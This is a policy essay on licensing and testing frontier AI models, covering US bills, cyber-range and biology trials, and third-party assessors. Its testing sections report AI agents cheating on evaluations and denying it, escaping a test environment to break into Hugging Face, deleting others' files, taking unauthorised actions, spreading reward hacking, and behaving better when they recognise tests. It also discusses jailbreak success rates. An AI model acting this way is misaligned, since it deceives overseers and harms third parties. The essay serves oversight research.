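Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to licensing itself in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that governments could stop them only with increasingly intrusive surveillance because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and too many people could afford it for officials to watch them all. Licensing, they write, would "at most, buy a few years of time".

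Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a licence cannot contain a given ability for ever, but a delay of a few years might be very valuable. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, the hospitals need time to repair it before anyone can run a similar model cheaply. The most capable models also tend to come first from a handful of well-known companies, which cannot easily ignore the law. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, though they still expect it to fail unless every capable developer cooperates.

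Their other objection is that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of applications use the same few models, one security flaw can affect all of them, and a few companies gain influence over what chatbots will discuss. They would prefer many academics, companies and charities to develop and examine advanced models in the open. Concentrated power is a serious drawback of licensing. However, openness works best in computer security when people can repair the flaws that others find, and nobody can repair every copy of a model once its developer has published it.

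Tom Wheeler, who chaired the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls overseeing more than three million radio spectrum licences. Broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop their licence duties, but kept the protection from competitors. Others broadcast without a licence. The FCC shut down one such station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

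The comparison with radio is weaker than it appears. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one excludes others. An AI regulator could approve any number of models, just as the FDA can approve several drugs for the same disease. Newcomers would still be at a disadvantage if applying cost many millions of dollars, but the government could reduce that burden by paying for tests or exempting less capable models.

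Wheeler wants a new agency to set standards for everyone who offers AI, based on its effects. This might well be fairer than licensing only the largest developers. His favourite precedent is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference. But engineers can measure a toy's signal in minutes, and Wheeler does not explain what the equivalent measurement would be for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

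### American policy since 2025

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. The bill would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including by having skilled attackers try to break its safeguards. Developers would have to take part and hand over the code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

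Unlike the FDA's drug approval process, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model however bad the report was. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the bill requires tests but gives the regulator no veto. The duty to take part applies even to a developer that has only begun a training run, but the ban on deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so the bill would not bar a company from using a model internally before the department had tested it. These gaps make more sense if the bill's aim is to learn. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is close to the gradual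 approach that Carpenter and Ezell favour.

In May 2026 the White House talked of reviewing AI models the way the FDA reviews drugs. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. The draft proposed voluntary government prescreening, according to The Washington Times (2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

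The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order also says that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

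Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, still saw some pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other firms' models. The disclaimer stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but not from using powers they already have under other laws.

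When Anthropic moved to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the U.S. government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. It brought Fable back weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private talks with the White House. OpenAI reportedly delayed ChatGPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

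In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes an FDA for AI because he expects officials to favour some companies and punish others. But he considers the informal system worse in some ways. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress, and a company can challenge its decisions. In the Fable case, the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous, or later safe enough to return.

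There was no standard beforehand. Defenders of the government could answer that some evidence about cyberattacks has to stay secret and that officials had to act quickly, but neither point explains why the standard was missing. Londoño's account is a strong argument against improvised approval, but it supports a licensing law at least as well as it supports having no licence. He asks Congress for clear rules with limits on the regulator's power, and a good licensing law would need both.

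Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before release. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September, after swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and that Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, though its decisions could be challenged in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall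 out in Senate*.

The White House chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

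Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also appeared that month, is the closest American proposal yet to a drug law for AI. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which has lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make models meet government standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

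The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

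## What tests of AI models and their safeguards can show

A government that can block a model needs evidence about it, and most of that evidence will come from tests. A legal condition could concern what the model can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how well the developer protects its weights, or what the model tends to do when nobody is attacking it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that can break into company networks may refuse nearly everyone who asks it to, but those refusals offer no protection once someone has stolen its weights.

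### Breaking into a simulated company

To test whether a model can hack, assessors build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for the model to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to resemble the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

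*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78 per cent success rate would have only about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12.

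The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice for a test of ability. It had also misconfigured a router. According to the technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), this error let the models pretend their connections came from inside the network. They still had no passwords, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, as an attacker would normally have to do. The range also had no security staff watching for intruders. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a real company unnoticed.

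Less than eight months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a much easier range, The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute estimated that the range's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. One version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did.

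Testers call a test saturated when the best models all score near the top. If a legislature had written The Last Ones into law in April, the test would still have identified dangerous models in December, but officials could not have used it to tell which of them were much more dangerous than the rest. Models can also get misleadingly high scores on old test questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39 per cent on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Harder tests exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

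A law that treats a model's failure on a named test as proof of safety would be more dangerous. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the AI Security Institute's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. In earlier work on two other ranges, the institute found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so an assessor who stopped every run at 10 million might well have declared the model harmless.

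A law that names a test also has to fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, all of which will go out of date. It would be better to define the ability in the statute and let officials choose and replace the test. OpenAI's safety policy takes a similar approach. It classes a model as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The company took precautions with Astra before release because its early tests could not rule that level out. This is a sensible default when a test can prove an ability much more easily than its absence.

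Models also cheat on these tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed in 41.5 per cent of attempts but solved the task honestly in only 26.1 per cent. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's own files. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five models for cheating in July and caught all of them, and that most denied it when asked. Cheating on a hacking test inflates the score and would make a regulator too strict, which is usually a safer mistake than letting a bad model through because it cheated on a test of good behaviour.

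### Novices in a laboratory

Software can simulate a computer network, but making a biological weapon involves skilled manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the comparison in the performance standard suggested earlier, between novices using a model and novices using a search engine.

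In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks. Of these, 77 were assigned at random to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent).

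The models would pass on those figures. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A standard calculation shows that a trial with the same base rate would need more than 600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

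The rest of the data suggests the models helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no help". A usable rule would have to state the largest improvement it tolerates and how confident the assessor must be that the true improvement is smaller.

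This kind of evidence is also slow to produce. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Their volunteers were also not expert users, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

Developers have to make these judgements faster. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biological risk thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The laboratory trial can't settle that doubt, because results from beginners following a known procedure are weak evidence of what an expert could invent with a much stronger model.

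### Safeguards under attack

The security company Gray Swan tests models' safeguards with prompts meant to get past them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4 per cent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent of those for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent 2.9 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in about 100. Real attempts do not fit that assumption. Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and in one set of results 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Only 1,179 people ever succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. The average rate therefore combines many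 people who would probably never succeed with a minority who succeed repeatedly, and the minority matters more to a regulator.

The danger may be smaller than these numbers imply. One forbidden answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, and a developer can suspend the accounts of users who keep asking. Safeguards are also improving. OpenAI says that in its own test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers will look for methods that OpenAI's test doesn't include.

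### The security of the weights

Those figures hold only while the weights are secure. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK institute found safeguards on downloadable models easy to bypass. Safeguards on a stolen copy are just as easy to bypass.

Public evidence is thinnest on the security of model weights, partly because a detailed report would help thieves. A developer can hire a team to try to steal the weights. If the team succeeds, the weights are not secure, but if it fails, a better-funded team might still succeed. Zero Energy is an indirect warning for AI developers, which are also companies doing sensitive research but have security staff and much larger networks.

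In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The barriers that failed were meant to contain agents rather than stop thieves, but the breach is a good reason for a regulator to test a developer's security instead of accepting a description of it.

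### How often agents cheat

The Hugging Face agents were reward hacking, the testers' term for getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Gray Swan tests how often this happens in ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

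GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. These differences are too large to be due to chance, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The results are useful to anyone choosing between these models.

The figures are much less useful for forecasting behavior in real use. If Astra cheated at the same rate in a million real tasks, it would cheat 8,000 times, but nobody knows whether real tasks lead to cheating more or less often than the scenarios do. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in that scenario, but not how it would behave in a different one.

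AI agents may also cheat at a different rate when they work with other agents, and a regulator who tested them one at a time would miss this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

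Reports from users cover a wider range of situations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents and rates 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well. They are more useful for finding kinds of failure that the test writers had not thought of.

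Some people see cheating on low-stakes tasks as a warning of worse behaviour, as in Cawley's (2026) *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic found some support for this view in an August study, described by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. However, a model's honesty in a low-stakes test, such as one about disk space, does not show what it would do if it had much more to gain.

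### Models that can recognise a test

A test of behaviour is misleading if the model can detect it, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, but detects nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Assessors would see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of their trials, and running more trials would not correct the error.

Developers train models on artificial scenarios that resemble the tests, so a model may learn to be careful when a situation looks artificial, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

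In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks, and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, which are probably better at telling the two apart.

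Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But they found that o3 acted covertly less often when its written reasoning mentioned being tested, and that this awareness was a cause of the difference. They could not rule out that it explained part of the fall after training.

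The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. For example, a model might fail a hacking test on purpose. It can't fake a success in the same way, so its ability to recognize tests mainly undermines evidence that it is safe and does not weaken the Zero Energy result.

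Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Assessors can also give the model access to real systems, but then any misbehaviour is real too. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation in August 2026.

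### Why rare catastrophes escape testing

Even a model that can't recognise tests may fail too rarely for a test to reveal it. A model that fails in one task in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). So assessors who see no failures in 3,000 such trials can rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones.

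If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. A test with no failures therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. For 25 scenarios that limit is 12 per cent, even if the scenarios are a random sample of real work. For 54,000 tasks it is one in 18,000, so a developer whose model handled a million similar tasks a day could still see 55 failures daily.

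Showing that catastrophes are rare enough would take an impractical number of trials. Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a day and a government will accept at most one catastrophe in ten years. The tolerable rate is then about one in 3.65 trillion tasks, and assessors would need about 11 trillion trials without a catastrophe to show that the model met it. At one cent a trial, that would cost $110 billion, and strictly speaking they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

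Engineers who face this problem in other fields concentrate their tests on dangerous conditions. If only one task in a million gives a model the chance to do serious harm, and assessors can recreate those tasks faithfully, 3,000 trials without serious harm would put an upper bound of about one in a billion on the overall rate. That is a great improvement, but still far above one in 3.65 trillion. The bound also depends on knowing every kind of dangerous situation and how often each arises, and it does not cover situations the assessors overlook.

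The calculation also assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. Someone who wants a weapon will keep changing the request until one version works, then reuse that version or share it. A failure that occurs once in a billion random tasks could then occur every time that person asks.

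## Leaving the specification to developers and outside assessors

A government that can't say which safeguards would make a model safe, or which test would prove that it is safe, can order the developer to write and follow its own safety plan. Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003).

Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries in which firms differ too much to all use the same device and regulators can't easily measure the result. In food processing, for example, contamination happens in different ways at a cannery and a fish smokehouse, and nobody can test every tin for bacteria. American rules from the 1990s therefore make seafood and meat processors identify where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record what they do when they miss a limit.

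The better reasons for making AI developers plan their own safeguards are that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is hard to measure and that developers' methods change every few months. Differences among developers are a weaker reason, because there are few of them and they are fairly similar.

### What planning laws achieved

The best evidence on compulsory planning comes from laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states required factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan to reduce it. Massachusetts required a state-certified planner to approve each plan, but let the factory decide whether to carry it out.

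In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in states with these planning laws to changes elsewhere. The laws reduced toxic releases by about 30 per cent, even though they mostly didn't require plants to reduce anything, but the effect lasted only about six years.

The reporting rules may also have made the improvement look larger than it was. Plants reported their own releases, and they did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a set amount of it. In a later paper on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this threshold could explain up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in releases there.

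The effect most likely faded because planning revealed easy ways to save money, and factories ran out of them. Chemicals cost money, so a manager who discovers a leak has a reason to fix it. An AI developer has a similar reason to protect its weights, because they are its main asset. It has much less reason to fix a model that gives too much help with pathogens, since the fix may annoy paying customers and the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Given Bennear's results, I would not be surprised if a planning law improved security more than it reduced misuse.

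### When the manufacturer certifies itself

The FAA goes further than requiring a plan and lets aircraft makers' employees certify much of the companies' work on its behalf. It has little choice but to delegate. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do everything itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first limited the software to moving the tail surface 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and react within four seconds. According to the House transport committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and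 judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test, but the agency did not.

The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported feeling undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and giving the FAA a say in who may act on its behalf.

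Delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees had worked well for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA still relies on it. But Boeing's employees were applying detailed written standards to a familiar kind of machine, under an agency with long experience of aircraft. People who certify AI models would have far fewer standards and much less experience to rely on, so it would be harder to catch a developer that left out an unfavorable result.

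### Safety cases and the people who write them

Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly, because operators can revise their safety arguments as it changes.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that external controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Developers can test the first claim most directly, but it becomes less believable with each generation of models. After the Zero Energy results, nobody could sensibly claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is too weak at hacking to cause a catastrophe.

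The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they look for ways it could fail instead.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how badly this can go. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and had not classified another 30 per cent. Most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe anyway. QinetiQ, an outside firm that was supposed to give independent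 advice, approved the work.

A regulator could reduce the bias by paying a second team to write the case against release. That team would need the same access to the model as the developer's staff, and enough time to use it.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as adequate

The FRONTIER Act would have developers write a plan and outside assessors judge it. Under the July 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives, assessors would decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this definition as the benchmark for assessors.

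Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, fifty times its cost, but the definition doesn't require it because the model passes without it.

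The definition requires only that *B* > *pL*, where *B* is the benefit, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss. British workplace law is stricter. It requires employers to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. The model in the example could have an almost 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if its benefits were $500 billion, and almost 20 per cent if they were $2 trillion. An assessor might refuse to read the definition so literally, but its wording allows that reading. It also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against money, or whose forecast of the benefits to use.

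Assessors have to weigh benefits, since a rule that ignored them would forbid almost anything. The FDA weighs them too, but a patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to gain from it. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model. The probability of such a catastrophe is also the number that assessors know least about. If one puts it at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, they will reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the tests available today could not show which is right.

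### Who chooses the numbers and the tests

The developer sets the initial thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must publish them in a framework that also explains how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Commerce Department under secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. Those requirements could include numbers, but the bill doesn't mandate any.

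An organisation that wants a licence as an assessor proposes its own tests. It submits a plan that sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary can grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The government therefore still has to judge whether the tests are good enough, though it does not have to design them.

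In the biological-weapons example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory, while an assessor's licensed plan might rely on trials with 150 novices. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which was about that size, would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. Somebody in the under secretary's office would have to notice the mismatch between the developer's threshold and the assessor's trial size, even though both choices could look reasonable.

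*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary on the bill, predicts that the office responsible for implementing it will be unprepared and underpowered. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses assessors instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Both views are reasonable, but if the statute doesn't specify the tests, the quality of the scheme depends on a few officials.

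### What happens after a bad report

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. The assessor would examine both internal use and public release, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would also have seven days to report any discovery that undermined an earlier finding.

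A developer that receives a regular report has 14 days to describe what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections. The assessor then has a week to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must publish it with secrets removed and send the government a response that includes the assessor's opinion.

The penalties are weaker than this timetable suggests. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, give it access, answer its reports or publish them. These fines do not cover failing to make the recommended corrections or to reach an acceptable level of mitigation. A separate section penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. As the bill stands, a developer would therefore take a clearer legal risk by ignoring its own framework than by ignoring the assessor's recommendations.

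The under secretary's regulations might close some of this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Publicity would also pressure the developer, and it could be punished for giving a false account of its corrections. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, who could issue an emergency order.

But a developer could release a model without waiting for a favourable report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objects that this leaves companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. That is a fair description of the July text, since the assessor's opinion might arrive months after the model's release.

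### Who keeps the assessors honest

Each developer would choose its own licensed assessor. That arrangement can make reports inaccurate, as it did in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who reported their pollution to the state. In an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent.

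The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Better auditing can therefore change what firms do, even when the standard stays the same.

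The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. The under secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an assessor's findings, and would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary on the bill, welcomes a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry. But the bill doesn't assign assessors at random or pay them from a common fund. Fathom wants a competitive market in verification, which could produce better methods but could also reward the most lenient assessor, as happened in Gujarat.

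Assessors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue a licensed assessor for the financial losses. Claims over death or serious injury would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and an assessor that had followed the rules would be immune even then. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, because one claim could exceed everything they owned, but this is far more protection than they need. A cap on damages, or liability for gross negligence, would give them more reason to be careful.

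The main check on an assessor is therefore the risk of losing its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the assessor seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or approved models that turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. If the developer was to blame, an assessor that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction could keep its licence.

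An assessor would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This ground for revocation could matter more in practice than poor mitigation, which may become obvious only after a disaster. Officials who took the clause seriously might have to revoke licences often, because the AI Security Institute's older hacking range went from unbeaten to too easy within months.

Regulators may be reluctant to revoke an assessor's approval. There will probably be few assessors because there are so few developers to serve, and each revocation would leave a developer looking for a replacement. The accounting industry had this problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large firms. When American prosecutors later investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters, they settled with the firm instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of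 leaving only three.

None of this is law yet. In September, the bill was still pending in the U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January. The scheme could still return in another form, since Democrats are preparing many new AI bills for when they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

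### Adequate safeguards or kept promises

A law can require a developer's safeguards to be good enough, or require only that the developer do what it said it would. Most of the rules now in force or close to it take the second approach.

| Rule | Who checks the developer's plan | Does anyone judge whether the safeguards are adequate? |
|---|---|---|
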